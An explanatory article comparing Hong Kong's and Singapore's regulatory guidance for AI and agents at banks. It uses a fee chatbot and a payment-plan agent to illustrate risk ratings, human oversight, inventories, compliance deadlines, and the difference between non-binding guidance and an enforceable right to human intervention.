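Julia Leung, who heads Hong Kong's securities regulator, thinks it is unrealistic for humans to review every step an agent takes, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). Sarah Breeden at the Bank of England holds the same view. Leung still wants humans to oversee the work and be accountable for it throughout. Her agency does not, however, supervise ordinary bank lending.

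### How a Singapore bank rates its AI

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) proposed that banks rate each use of AI on three dimensions. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes them as follows:

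- **Impact** is the possible consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it.
- **Complexity** comes from the technology, its novelty or the data.
- **Reliance** depends on how much people are involved in the process or oversee it.

The final version also has banks consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the AI has, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Banks then apply controls that match the risk.

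The way a bank combines the three dimensions can change the result a great deal. Suppose it scores each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds them up:

| | Fee chatbot, answers unreviewed | Payment-plan agent, officer approves | Payment-plan agent, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Complexity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reliance | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The chatbot and the agent with an approver get the same total, although a wrong fee usually costs a customer a few dollars and an unsuitable payment plan can lead to her losing her car. The bank should apply strict controls whenever the impact score is high, whatever the total.

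The approver also lowers the agent's total from 8 to 6, even if she approves every plan without reading it. A bank could therefore improve the agent's rating by adding an approver who catches no errors. The MAS draft offers a partial remedy. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* explains that the draft distinguishes inherent risk, before controls, from residual risk, after them. If the bank treats the approver as a control, her presence can lower only the residual rating, and the bank should lower that rating only after testing whether she catches errors.

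Banks also have to keep an inventory of their AI systems, listing each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. The entry for the payment-plan agent might list payment pauses of up to one month for borrowers who meet fixed criteria as the approved use, and the head of collections as the accountable person. If staff used the agent for longer pauses, an auditor could see that they had exceeded the approved use.

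### A fee chatbot and a payment-plan agent

The two approaches lead to different amounts of review for the same systems:

| | Chatbot that explains fees | Agent that grants payment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, early stage | A person keeps control of the answers, and customers can opt out where practicable | A person keeps control of plans and refusals, and borrowers can opt out or ask for a person where practicable |
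| Hong Kong, later | Some oversight continues, and the bank chooses the form | The bank still chooses the form, but has to justify it by the higher risk |
| Singapore | Controls match the modest harm | Stricter scrutiny and stronger controls, but the bank chooses the form of review |

Hong Kong treats the fee chatbot more strictly than Singapore does, at least at first. If an employee had to approve each answer, customers would wait almost as long as they would for a person. A Hong Kong bank could have employees use the chatbot for the first few months and check its answers before sending them, then let customers use it directly. In Singapore, the bank could more easily let customers use it from the start, provided it had tested the answers and kept checking a sample.

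A Singapore bank would still need more than a basic AI policy for the chatbot. MAS accepts basic policies where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as when employees use AI to proofread emails or summarize internal meetings. A chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a month with a 0.5% error rate gives 100 wrong answers a month. The bank is accountable for those answers even if another company built the chatbot. If the bank can't reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to an acceptable level, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

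For the payment-plan agent, Singapore's approach may protect borrowers better in the long run, because the agent's potential for harm doesn't shrink over time. The Straits Times reports that MAS expects stricter scrutiny of AI used in credit decisions and other activities with a high impact on customers. A payment plan has a high impact on the customer, even though it isn't a new loan. But MAS has not specified prior approval for such decisions, so a bank could propose fixed eligibility rules and sampling instead. Those controls might be enough for granting a standard one-month pause, but not for refusing one.

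MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. It has also published a white paper with industry on safeguards for agents, called SAFR. According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, the proposed framework sets out how to authorize an agent's actions, how to bring in human oversight and what to record at each decision. Under this approach, a bank could let its agent grant a one-month pause but automatically send a three-month request to an officer.

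Banks have to meet Singapore's expectations on board oversight, inventories and risk ratings from 7 October 2027, but have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on human oversight, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. A bank could therefore rate its payment-plan agent as high-risk and run it for another year before the human oversight controls were due. It should arrange human review before launching the agent.

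### Guidance compared with a right

None of these documents is legislation. Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines* describes the Hong Kong guidelines as nonbinding, though the HKMA could still fault a bank that ignored them for weak controls. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence either, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses how risky a bank is. The HKMA's discussion paper and the SAFR white paper carry even less weight because they only propose ideas. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) warns that regulators may take enforcement action even without a specific AI law, particularly after an incident that affects consumers.

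Guidance of this kind and an individual right to human intervention, like the EU's, protect different people. Testing and monitoring can help every borrower, including those who never complain and those the agent never offers a plan. But the bank rates its own system, chooses the form of review and decides when to relax it, and borrowers can't enforce the guidance if the bank judges badly. Borrowers can enforce a right to human intervention even if the bank has rated its agent as low-risk, but the right covers only certain decisions and leaves the bank to decide how thoroughly to test the agent beforehand. A bank could therefore respect the right in every case and still wrongly refuse hundreds of borrowers who never ask for a person.
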